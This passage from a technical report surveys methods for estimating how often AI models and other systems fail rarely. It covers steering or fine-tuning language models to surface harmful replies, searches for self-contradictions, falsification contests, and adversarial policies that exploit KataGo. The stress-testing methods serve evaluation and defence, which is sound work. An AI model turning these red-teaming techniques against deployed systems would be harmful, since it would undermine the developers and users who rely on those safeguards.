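Suppose one input in 10,000 comes that close, 60% of those are true failures, and 80% of true failures come that close. The failure rate is then $0.0001 \times 0.6/0.8$, or 7.5 in 100,000. However, the 80% has to be estimated from labelled failures. If those are all of familiar kinds, the 80% will be too high and the estimated failure rate too low.

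Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even if the tester stops splitting early. If the estimates at each level aren't too high on average, there is at most a 5% chance that the running estimate ever exceeds 20 times the true probability. This makes gross overestimates unlikely, but a tester worried about hidden faults would rather have a guarantee against underestimates. In a search for contradictions, the method would be most useful with rules about yes-or-no answers, such as the bail decisions, where the output gives no sign of a near miss.

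### Rare replies to a fixed question

A language model's replies to the same question vary, so it may answer consistently a thousand times and then contradict itself. In 2026, four groups published methods for estimating how often a single prompt produces a rare reply. Because the prompt is fixed, the tester has to change how the model replies rather than sample better questions.

Angell and colleagues do this by steering. They take the model's average internal activity on harmful replies, subtract the average on safe ones, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. A harmful reply $y$ from the steered model $q$ then gets the weight

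$$w(y)=\prod_t\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $p$ is the original model and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. These products can vary enormously. If two replies of 200 tokens differ in this ratio by 2% per token, one weight is over 50 times the other. The researchers limit the problem by mixing the steered model's choices with the original's, or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens, so that only those tokens affect the weight. They then choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

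This method needs examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to get if the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of the model to produce the behaviour. The training raises a smooth stand-in for the behaviour, such as the average log-probability of a forbidden word, and penalizes the copy for departing from the original at each token. If the penalty is too weak, the copy produces the behaviour in only a few easy ways and the estimates come out far too low. Yang and colleagues therefore strengthen the penalty whenever the weights on the samples become too uneven.

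They tested it mainly on whether a given word would appear in a reply. They could measure the true rates precisely without waiting for the word to appear, by adding the probabilities the model gave it at each position where it hadn't yet appeared. In 50-token replies from GPT-2, for words with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, about 1,100 samples from the altered copy were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Plain sampling would have needed 92 million. Training each altered copy used another 38,400 replies, and with everything counted, the method was about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling.

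The method saved much less work when the event was three words all appearing, in any order. For the rarest such event, with a probability of about four in a million, plain sampling took 11 times as much work as the method. For the most common, at 0.7%, the method took nearly 150 times as much work as plain sampling, because plain sampling needed only 455 replies.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics that doesn't train or steer the model. It multiplies the probability of every reply by $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the reply's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt. With $\lambda=20$, a reply that scores 0.3 becomes about 400 times as likely relative to one that scores zero. To sample from the tilted distribution, the method takes an ordinary reply, cuts it off at a random point and generates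 a new ending. It always keeps the new version if the score rises, and sometimes keeps it if the score falls. It then combines samples from several values of $\lambda$ to calculate the original probabilities. The paper demonstrates the method on a model of children's stories, estimating how often the model wrote something very hard to read.

Yang and colleagues tried the technique on their word events. It was accurate at moderate rates but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even though it used 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. They attribute this to the technique changing replies only slightly at each step, which makes isolated types of reply hard to reach.

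*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits some replies into several copies while the model is still writing them. Suppose 100 partly written replies each have a weight of 0.01, and four look likely to turn toxic. The method groups replies by how likely they look to turn toxic and gives each group the same number of continuations. The four become 50 copies with a weight of 0.0008 each, and the other 96 are reduced to 50 with a weight of 0.0192 each. If five continuations from the first group turn toxic and none from the second do, the estimated rate of toxic replies is $5\times0.0008=0.4\%$. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the replies, but poor grouping wastes computation.

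In the main example, grouping by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show where it is heading. The best average estimate, taken over 40 runs, was within 1% of the reference rate, but this was partly luck, because individual runs varied by more than the rate itself.

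| Method | What is random | Models tested | Rarest rate checked | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting conditions | Simulated car and humanoid | About 1 in 110,000 | 14-fold and 34-fold |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion | – |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | The same transformers | 1 in a billion | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Inputs | Digit classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B | Populations with 1 attacker in 1,000 | – |
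| Angell and colleagues | Replies | Phi-4 and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | 10- to 20-fold |
| Dorman and colleagues | Replies | Story model with 8 million parameters | About 1 in 100,000, in a test by Yang and colleagues | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies | GPT-2 (120 million), Gemma 2 (2.6 billion) | 1 in a billion | Median 5,670-fold for single words rarer than 1 in 10 million |
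| Liu and colleagues | Replies | Story model (33 million), Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | About 1 in 80,000 | About twofold at best in the main example |

Some of these checks are much stronger than others. Yang and colleagues knew their rarest rates to within about 1%. An event with a rate of one in a billion would appear only about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion samples. Liu and colleagues' rate of one in 80,000 is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million. A rate of one in 10,000 in Angell and colleagues' reference data is based on a single reply. Angell and colleagues also estimate a rate of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which no practical amount of plain sampling could confirm.

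### Applying the correction to contradictions

None of these groups estimated how often a model contradicts itself. A contradiction involves at least two answers, so a tester who alters the model in both chats has to multiply the weights of the two replies. If the search also favours certain questions, the tester has to multiply by a weight for the questions too. If a fixed procedure builds the related questions from the first one, that weight depends only on how often the search picks the first question.

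Importance sampling may be unnecessary for short answers, because a tester who can see the probability of each answer can calculate the chance of a contradiction directly. Altering the model becomes useful when the model reasons before answering, because the tester would otherwise have to sample a great many chains of reasoning to find the rare ones that lead to a contradiction.

The stand-in for the event has to cover every kind of contradiction. A tester might train a copy of the model to give high forecasts for both a question and its negation. That copy would find pairs whose forecasts add up to more than 120%, but would tend to miss pairs that add up to less than 80%. Training two copies, one for each direction, would be safer. The tester can then add the two failure rates, because no pair can be in both groups.

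A tester may also change the cutoff after seeing the results, for example by counting violations above 0.1 instead of 0.2. Samples from Liu and colleagues' method remain usable because the original model wrote all of them. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cutoff, which raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000, their reused samples gave estimates within about 14% of the true rate. Two methods that target a particular event gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated their samples on the original, narrower event.

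Searching over questions is difficult in a different way, because the tester must know how likely each question is under the reference distribution. This is easy with templates. If a template has 50 countries and 20 years, every question has a probability of one in 1,000, and the tester can ask about France as often as seems useful. An investigator model like the one Li and colleagues trained also has known probabilities for the questions it writes. But nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular sentence, so the tester can compute the weight only if the reference distribution is itself a program, such as another language model with fixed instructions.

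Uesato and colleagues' approach works without those probabilities when the questions come from real users. Suppose a developer has a million logged questions and a predictor that takes little compute to run, which marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. The tester runs all 10,000 plus a random 1% of the remaining 990,000, or 19,900 tests in all. Each violation among the suspicious questions counts once, and each violation among the others counts 100 times. If the tester finds 30 violations among the suspicious questions and one among the others, the estimated failure rate is 130 in a million. This method needs about a fiftieth as many tests as running every question, though a million questions are too few to reveal much about faults that occur once in ten million.

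That one ordinary question accounts for 100 of the 130. If its apparent contradiction comes from a badly written negation, the estimate falls to 30 in a million, while a false alarm among the suspicious questions would change the estimate by only one in a million. The tester should therefore check the violations with the largest weights by hand first.

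## Which search finds more violations for the same cost?

In most experiments that compare search with random sampling, search finds more severe violations. Where violations are common, random sampling often does as well, and sometimes better. The size of search's advantage is hard to state because the experiments measure different things and count costs differently.

A fair comparison of two searches has to report the time to the first violation, the number of violations, their severity, their diversity and how realistic the inputs are. Suppose two testers each run 100,000 tests on the same model. One finds a violation after 50 tests and then finds 300 more violations, nearly all rewordings of the first. The other finds nothing for 5,000 tests and ends up with 12 unrelated violations. The first tester was quicker and found more, but a developer would probably learn more from the second,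 because the 12 violations may come from 12 separate faults. That could change if the first tester's violations were much more severe, or if the second tester's came from questions that nobody would ask.

### The genetic search on Leela

Fluri and colleagues compared how well random sampling and a genetic search find violations of the rule that turning a pawnless chess board around doesn't change who is winning. Each method analysed 50,000 boards, and Leela searched 1,600 nodes per evaluation, four times as many as in the main tests.

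The search began with 1,000 random boards on which both sides had the same four pieces. A board's fitness was the gap between Leela's evaluation of it and Leela's evaluation of the same board rotated by 180 degrees. In each generation, the algorithm selected boards by tournament, each time drawing a tenth of the population at random and keeping the board with the largest gap. It then paired the selected boards and exchanged pieces between them. For example, if both sides had a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the two knights could be swapped with the two bishops. Finally, it altered each board slightly, perhaps by moving a piece, flipping or rotating the board, changing whose turn it was, or replacing one type of piece with another for both sides.

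The search restarted with 1,000 new random boards after 20 generations, or sooner if a stopping rule applied. A full cycle takes about 20,000 boards, so the budget was enough for two and a half cycles.

Which method finds more violations depends on the threshold for counting one. The researchers ran the search three times, with only small differences between the runs. The first run found up to nine times as many severe violations as random sampling. The second found even more, including a board on which the two evaluations differed by more than 1.0, a larger gap than any that random sampling found. But random sampling found more mild violations. The two evaluations differed by more than 0.05 on 15.0% of the random boards (about 7,500) and 8.9% of the boards from the search (about 4,450).

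Even the result for mild violations may come from a difference in scoring. In the main experiment on random boards, a board's score was its largest gap across seven rotations and reflections, while the genetic search used a single rotation. If the researchers also scored the random boards in this comparison across all seven, each board had seven chances to show a gap and needed eight evaluations instead of two. That would total 400,000 evaluations, compared with 100,000 for the genetic search. The genetic search would then have found more violations per evaluation at the 0.05 threshold too, with violations on 4.5% of evaluations compared with 1.9% for random boards.

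The researchers' online summary, which accompanied an earlier version of the paper, gives a factor of up to 40 instead of nine. It compares 0.4% of the boards from the search with 0.01% of random boards. Out of 50,000 boards, 0.01% is about five. Because of rounding alone, the true count could have been anywhere from three to seven, and the ratio anywhere from about 25 to 75. Such factors tend to be largest, and least certain, at thresholds where random sampling finds only a few violations.

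The percentages also don't measure how many different weaknesses the search found. With tournaments of 100 boards, the average winner ranks about tenth in the population of 1,000, so the descendants of a few boards soon make up most of the population. Two hundred bad boards from the search could be variations on a handful of positions, whereas the random boards are independent of one another. Restarts help, but only a few fit into the budget. Pawnless boards with so many pieces hardly ever occur in real games, so neither method has an advantage in realism.

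### Rewording the most important fact

The genetic search used only Leela's evaluations, so it was a black-box method. For a white-box comparison, Fluri and colleagues used a model that predicts whether the facts of a legal case amount to a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They took 500 cases and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each, then checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. They chose the fact at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they chose the one with the highest weight in the model's final attention layer.

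Rewording a random fact changed few verdicts, and only where the original prediction was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact that received the most attention flipped half of the predictions of "no violation" but only 7% of the predictions of "violation". The researchers attribute this difference to a strong bias towards finding violations.

Both versions used one rewording per case, and the attention weights came from a run that the tester needed anyway, so the two methods used nearly the same amount of compute. The white-box method did far better. But choosing a fact at random is a weak form of black-box testing. If a case has 25 facts, a black-box tester could delete each in turn, see which deletion changes the prediction most, and reword that fact. The 25 extra runs would take much more compute but would probably find many of the same flips. The experiment therefore shows that attention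 can save those runs, but not that a black-box tester would miss the contradictions.

The model was also small, built on a language model from 2020, and it gave each fact a single weight. A current language model has many sets of attention weights, and different sets may give the most weight to different facts. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for models such as GPT-4.

### Competitions between search tools

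Engineers have compared search tools for cars, aircraft and other machines every year since 2017 in a contest called ARCH-COMP. Under the rules described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each tool makes ten attempts to break each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers record how many attempts succeed and how many simulations the successful ones take on average, and they publish the same figures for random sampling.

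Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, added their own tool to the 2025 results. It uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to read the requirement and the latest results and propose the next input. The language model does the searching here and isn't the system under test. To save money, they allowed only 100 simulations per attempt. For six of the 21 requirements, the table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded and the average number of simulations per successful attempt.

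| Requirement | Random sampling | Best competition tool | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays at or below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car's engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (7.6) | 10 (2.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 1 (923.0) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Five cars in a line obey a rule about the gaps between them | 10 (28.5) | 10 (31.4) | 10 (17.1) |
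| A levitating magnet settles near its target position | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| Pressure in a steam condenser stays within limits | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

Random sampling succeeded in every attempt on 12 of the 21 requirements and never succeeded on six, while the best competition tool for each requirement always succeeded. In the row about five cars, random sampling needed slightly fewer simulations than the best tool. That difference is well within chance, because the average of ten such attempts has a standard error of about nine simulations, but the tool's more elaborate search gave no benefit there.

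The speed limit in the first row shows why random sampling sometimes fails. At full throttle with no braking, the car reaches only 120.2 in 20 seconds, just over the limit. Easing off after about 17 seconds keeps it to 119.6. Almost every combination of throttle and brake passes, and 15,000 random simulations produced no violation. GPT-5 mini tried full throttle first, as a person would.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested how much it helps to describe the system in words. When a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, was given only numbered inputs and robustness values, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to find a violation of the speed limit, and it failed in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt stated the requirement and named the throttle, brake and speed, it succeeded every time and needed an average of 1.4 simulations. A similar benefit seems likely in a search for contradictions,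 where the inputs are sentences and a language model may be able to guess which ones will produce a contradiction.

GPT-5 mini did much worse with the magnet. The limit of 100 simulations doesn't explain this, because random sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average, so it would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time. In the 2026 contest, another tool that used a language model, GPT-5, broke the car's speed limit on its first simulation. But it needed 161 simulations on average to break a requirement about fourth gear, compared with 48 for random sampling.

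### When the guide misleads

A search can do worse than random sampling if its score leads it away from violations. One requirement in the 2026 contest was that if the car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 50 for the first eight seconds. Breaking this requires a low engine speed and a high road speed together. Random sampling broke it in all ten attempts, while two of the tools did so in only four and six.

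The robustness of such a rule is the larger of two numbers: how far the engine goes above 3,000, and how far the car stays below 50. Suppose the engine reaches 3,400. The first number is 400 and the second is at most 50, so the road speed has no effect on the score. The search can lower the score only by slowing the engine, and the obvious way to do that also slows the car. (The tool with six successes was at a further disadvantage, because it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the car.)

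*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) addresses a related question by training neural networks to generate tests, using predictions of each test's robustness. On most problems, the trained generators succeeded at least as often as random ones, and on several they did significantly better. They did clearly worse on a problem about an engine's mixture of air and fuel. The researchers concluded that the trained generators do better when the predictions are accurate for tests that come close to failing.

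Flat scores are another weakness. A car is either in first gear or not, so the robustness of a rule about gears stays at fixed levels. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues blame this for GPT-5 mini's failures on two of the gear requirements. A consistency rule about yes-or-no answers would have the same problem.

Changing the distribution of inputs can help more than changing the search. With one way of describing throttle and brake signals, random sampling found a violation of the first-gear rule in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. When the contest required signals to stay constant between jumps, random sampling found one in every attempt, after an average of 20.5 simulations. A tester looking for contradictions might get a similar improvement from better question templates, without any search. The new failure rate would apply to the new templates.

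### Costs that the counts leave out

The contest counts simulations, but some of the work happens before the first one. For one tool, engineers studied each system and wrote down what a dangerous input would look like. For the first-gear rule, they set the search to aim for initial throttle settings of 35%, 0% and 50%. Another team chose some of its settings by trial and error. Corso and colleagues report that the most successful tool in 2019 needed only one simulation on some problems "after training", and they suggest comparing running times as well. GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds per simulation on the car, so a tool with a faster optimizer could run many more in the same time.

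Averages that include only successful attempts can be badly misleading. On one artificial problem in the 2026 contest, random sampling succeeded once, after eight simulations, and failed in the other nine attempts. Another tool succeeded eight times, averaging 203.5 simulations per success. Random sampling looks about 25 times faster by this measure. If we count each failed attempt as 1,500 simulations, random sampling used about 13,500 simulations to find its one violation, while the other tool used about 580 per violation.

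Ten attempts are also too few to tell good tools apart. A tool that succeeds in all ten could still have a true success rate as low as 69%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives such an interval for each success rate in its comparison. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the tools in the 2024 contest had nearly the same success rates but differed considerably in how many simulations they needed.

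Khandait and colleagues named no winner in 2026, saying no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others. FReaK, the best tool on 20 of the 21 requirements in the 2025 comparison, didn't take part. The organisers check reported violations with an independent program, which couldn't confirm some results from one tool that samples signals only at separate moments and so misses what happens between them. A count of contradictions in an AI model would need the same kind of independent check.

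These contests probably understate the value of search for very rare contradictions. Random sampling found violations of most of the requirements within a few hundred simulations, so the failures can't have been very rare. On Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid, which failed far more rarely, search cut the median time to the first failure by a factor of 3,100.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

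Programs that play the board game Go provide the best evidence that a search can find severe failures in a system far stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. The researchers trained an adversary to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its output on any position but had no access to the weights or gradients, so the method falls between black-box and white-box search.

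The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It plays badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture. People have since learned to win the same way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the training data. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new program around a transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network KataGo uses. "Visits" in the table measure how much the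 defended program searches before each move.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
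| Transformer network | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. KataGo's extra training stopped the original adversary completely, and the nine rounds of training cut its successors' win rate to a few per cent. New attacks also became harder. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, even after 1,401 days of computing on a single graphics processor. But finding a new attack still took much less computing power than building the defended program. The fresh attacker used under 5% as much, and the attacker that gave away two stones used 6%.

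In consistency testing, old violations are a poor test of a repaired model. If a developer trains a model on a thousand contradictions and it then passes all of them, it has passed the same kind of test that KataGo did. A new search against the repaired model is a much harder test.

However, nearly all the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring attack. The one clear exception got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. The researchers found it by starting from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, which suggests that a search should begin from several starting points.

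Tseng and colleagues compared attacks with defences, not with random sampling, so their results don't give a ratio like the factor of nine in chess. The fresh attacker alone also used about 19 times as many processor-days as all of Fluri and colleagues' chess experiments, which took 73.5 processor-days on a different type of processor.

### Equal budgets on language models

Two searches of a language model can make the same number of queries but use very different amounts of computation. A query that produces a one-word answer takes far less computation than one that produces thousands of words of reasoning. A search that uses a second language model to write the questions also has to run that model. If calls to the two models take equal computation, and each test needs one call to the question writer and two to the model being tested, the search uses 1.5 times as much computation per test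 as random sampling from a template, so it has to find 1.5 times as many violations per test to be as efficient.

Gradients add little computation when the answers are short. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradients for a question and its negation take about as much as six forward passes. Testing the 64 word swaps ranked highest by gradient takes another 128 forward passes, two per swap, for a total of 134. A black-box tester could try 67 random swaps with the same computation. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 64 top-ranked swaps are better than 67 random ones.

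Swaps chosen using the gradient usually work better than random ones on ordinary text classifiers and small language models, judging by the attacks on news classifiers and GPT-2. For a model that reasons at length before answering, the gradient is much noisier, and 67 random swaps might do just as well. A black-box search guided by a language model could beat both, because it can choose swaps that make sense together.

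Training is the other large use of the question budget. An investigator model that needs 50,000 practice questions before it finds its first contradiction has used half of a budget of 100,000. It may still be worth training if the tester can use it on many later models. Yang and colleagues rightly counted the replies used for training when they compared their method with plain sampling.

### An experiment that would settle it

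A decisive comparison would need an open model that rarely contradicts itself, because a tester can't calculate gradients for a closed one. The questions should come from templates with blanks for details such as countries, dates and amounts, so that every method would search the same set and a fixed procedure could write valid negations.

The tester should first choose a threshold that about one pair of questions in 10,000 exceeds. Random sampling of 100,000 pairs would then find about ten violations, usually between four and 17, which is enough to calculate a meaningful ratio. The other three methods would be a genetic search over the blanks, a language model that reads earlier results and proposes new questions, and word swaps ranked by gradient. All four methods would get the same amount of computation, including training, tuning, rejected questions and repeated answers. At one cent per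 pair, 20 runs of each method would cost $80,000 in total.

People should then check a sample of violations from each method without knowing which method found them, and the tester should ask the questions again to rule out noise. To measure diversity, the tester could change one blank at a time and see which change makes the violation disappear. If 80 violations disappear when 29 February becomes 28 February, they probably have the same cause. To judge realism, the tester could have people rate how likely anyone would be to ask each question.

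The tester could repeat the experiment with a higher threshold, exceeded by perhaps one pair in ten million, to see whether search helps more when violations are rarer. At that threshold, random sampling would almost certainly find nothing, so the tester would compare the searches with one another.

The most useful comparison would be between the gradient search and the language model that proposes questions. If they find about the same number of separate causes of contradictions, outside testers lose little by not seeing inside a closed model. If the gradient search finds many more, outside testers will miss contradictions that the closed model's developer could have found.

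## What does a search that finds nothing show?

In 50,000 random chess boards, Fluri and colleagues found no gap above 1.0 between Leela's two evaluations, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of such gaps is 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. Yet one of their three genetic searches found such a gap. Both results can be right, because if one board in a million has such a gap, a random sample of 50,000 will contain none 95% of the time, while a search that moves towards larger gaps may still find one.

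A tester who had made only one of the other two genetic runs would have analysed 50,000 boards and found no sign of a fault that exists.

The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to such a run because boards bred by a genetic search aren't independent draws from the reference distribution. Only the 1,000 boards at the start of each cycle are random draws. The budget allowed about three cycles, so a clean run supports a bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, about 17 times weaker than the bound from random sampling. The other 47,000 boards must also provide some evidence, since the search concentrated on positions where Leela's outputs disagreed, but how much depends on what the tester is willing to assume about the model or the search.

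### Modelling the untested inputs

If similar inputs give similar results, each test also provides information about nearby inputs. Pedrielli and colleagues use this in Part-X, an algorithm that divides the possible inputs into regions and tries to label each region as safe or failing.

Part-X starts with the full range of inputs, which forms a box. It runs a few dozen tests and fits a Gaussian process with predicted robustness $\hat f(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$. It labels the region safe if even a cautious prediction stays above zero everywhere:

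$$\min_x\big[\hat f(x) - z\,s(x)\big] > 0,$$

where $z$ is about 2 for 95% confidence. Suppose the lowest prediction in a region is 12 feet above the ground. With a standard deviation of 3 feet there, the cautious prediction is about 6 feet and the region passes. With a standard deviation of 8 feet, the cautious prediction is about −4 feet, so Part-X cuts the region in two and tests each half. It labels a region as failing if even an optimistic prediction stays below zero. It also keeps testing the regions it has labelled, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. At the end, it estimates what share of the box fails.

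Pedrielli and colleagues tried this on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. They varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and required it to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. For each starting altitude, they made 50 runs of 5,000 tests with Part-X and 50 with random sampling. The last two columns give Part-X's estimate of how many inputs in a million lead to a crash, and the upper end of a 95% interval based on the variation between runs.

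| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Crashes per million inputs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Crashes are possible at 2,338.4 feet, but 46 of the 50 Part-X runs missed them. At 2,338.5 feet, no run found a crash, yet the estimate barely changed. Its interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show whether the aircraft can crash at that altitude.

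The result at 2,350 feet is much stronger. The aircraft came no closer than 11.6 feet to the ground in any test, and the upper limit is 0.048 in a million. The 250,000 random tests at that altitude also produced no crash, but the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 12 in a million. Part-X's limit is 250 times lower because it assumes that the aircraft's altitude changes smoothly with the starting angles.

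The guarantees for Part-X require robustness to be smooth within each region, though it may jump between regions. They also assume the tester knows the settings of the Gaussian process, such as how quickly the similarity between inputs fades with distance. If robustness doesn't fall around a fault and the fault is narrower than the gaps between tests, Part-X can label the region safe with high confidence.

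The failing share differs from the probability that a failing input exists, although Pedrielli and colleagues also interpret it as that probability. At 2,300 feet, some inputs certainly lead to a crash, but fewer than one in 1,000 do. The failing share equals the failure rate only if every input in the box is equally likely.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, allow some inputs to be likelier than others, and need only a pass or fail from each test. Their Gaussian process predicts the probability that each input fails. Every round consists of three tests. One goes where the prediction is most uncertain, one goes to the predicted edge of a failing region, and one goes inside a predicted failing region. All three favour likely inputs, at least early on. After the last round, the method lays a fine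 grid over the inputs and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the likelihood of grid point $x_i$ in use, and $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if the predicted probability of failure is at least one half and 0 otherwise.

They applied this to a neural network that finds runways in camera images, so that an aircraft can land itself. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, but the estimated failure probability was only 0.58%, because most of the tests used unlikely or difficult conditions. They would have expected about six failures in 999 randomly sampled tests.

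In an experiment on an artificial problem with two separate failing regions, 90 tests divided among all three kinds gave an estimated failure probability that was off by 3.6% on average. With all 90 tests at the predicted edges, the estimate was off by 94%, because such a search can use every test on one failing region and miss the other. Exploring uncertain areas alone gave an error of 4.4%, although only 4% of those tests found a failure. A tester who wants to draw conclusions from a null result should therefore reserve some tests for inputs that don't seem likely to fail.

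The formula is of little use when no test fails. The predicted probability of failure will then normally stay below one half everywhere, so $\hat p$ will be zero whether the tester ran 30 tests or 999. The tester would also have to look at the uncertainty of the predictions, as Part-X does.

Both methods become impractical when there are many inputs. Moss and colleagues used a grid with 500 values for each of two inputs, or 250,000 points. With ten inputs, the same spacing would take about $10^{27}$ points. They suggest replacing the grid with adaptive sampling in such cases, but the Gaussian process would still need enough tests to cover the space. If Part-X halved each of 20 inputs once, it would create about a million regions and, at ten tests per region, need about ten million tests.

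Some searches for contradictions might be simple enough. The question "Will this company's revenue exceed a given amount by a given date?" has only two inputs, the amount and the date, and a model's forecasts should change gradually with both. The violation score probably changes gradually too, although a fault that affects only 29 February would be a spike one day wide. Chess is less suitable because moving one pawn by one square can turn a draw into a loss.

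### Estimating the chance of something new

Engineers can judge a whole bridge from tests at a few critical points because a physical structure behaves continuously. John Rushby, a computer scientist, argued in the early 1990s that software gives no such basis for inferring untested cases from tested ones. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, answers that newer statistical methods don't need continuity. A tester can instead count how often the tests still reveal new behaviour.

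The method comes from ecology, where researchers who have caught some of the insects in a forest want to know how many belong to species they haven't seen. A software tester sorts each test into a category, such as the path it took through the program, and treats the categories as species. If $f_1$ categories have appeared exactly once in $n$ tests, the chance that the next test falls into a new category is about

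$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate. If we set one test aside, its category is new relative to the other tests only if it appears once in the full set. That is true for $f_1$ of the $n$ tests, so the next test should have a chance of about $f_1/n$ of showing a new category.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL on a program that decodes images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was $447/63{,}600{,}000$, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 95 in 124.8 million, or 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Since a first crash would count as new behaviour, Böhme treats the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one.

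If the inputs were independent, however, the zero-failure formula would give a much smaller upper bound on the probability of a crash, about 0.05 in a million after 12 hours. The Good–Turing estimate covers every kind of new behaviour, most of it harmless, and is more useful for deciding whether to continue the search. The expected wait for AFL to find a new path was about a minute and a half after 12 hours and about 15 minutes after 24 hours.

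Böhme also gives a formula for predicting how many new paths a longer run will find. But AFL, like other fuzzers, builds on its earlier successes, and this adaptive bias can make forecasts too high or too low. From the counts at 12 hours, the formula predicts about 370 new paths over the next 12 hours, but AFL found only about 150. In another forecast, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes and was predicted to reach 71.7% at 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%, a jump Böhme attributes to the adaptive search. In a wider evaluation on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate despite the bias, and improved as the runs got longer.

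A jump like this matters a great deal after a null result. A search for contradictions might find nothing new in 100,000 tests and then reach a type of question that the model handles badly. Böhme suggests adapting a correction from ecology that weights each observation by its chance of being in the sample, much as importance sampling does. This requires knowing those chances, which few searches record. Testers can also check how far off earlier forecasts were by comparing them with later results while the search is running.

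The estimate also depends on how the tester defines the categories. Suppose a tester asks 100,000 random questions and their negations, and sorts the results by topic, type of date and size of the gap. If 40 categories appear only once, the estimated chance that the next result falls in a new category is 0.04%. If the tester merges similar topics and only five categories then appear once, the estimate falls to 0.005% with no extra tests.

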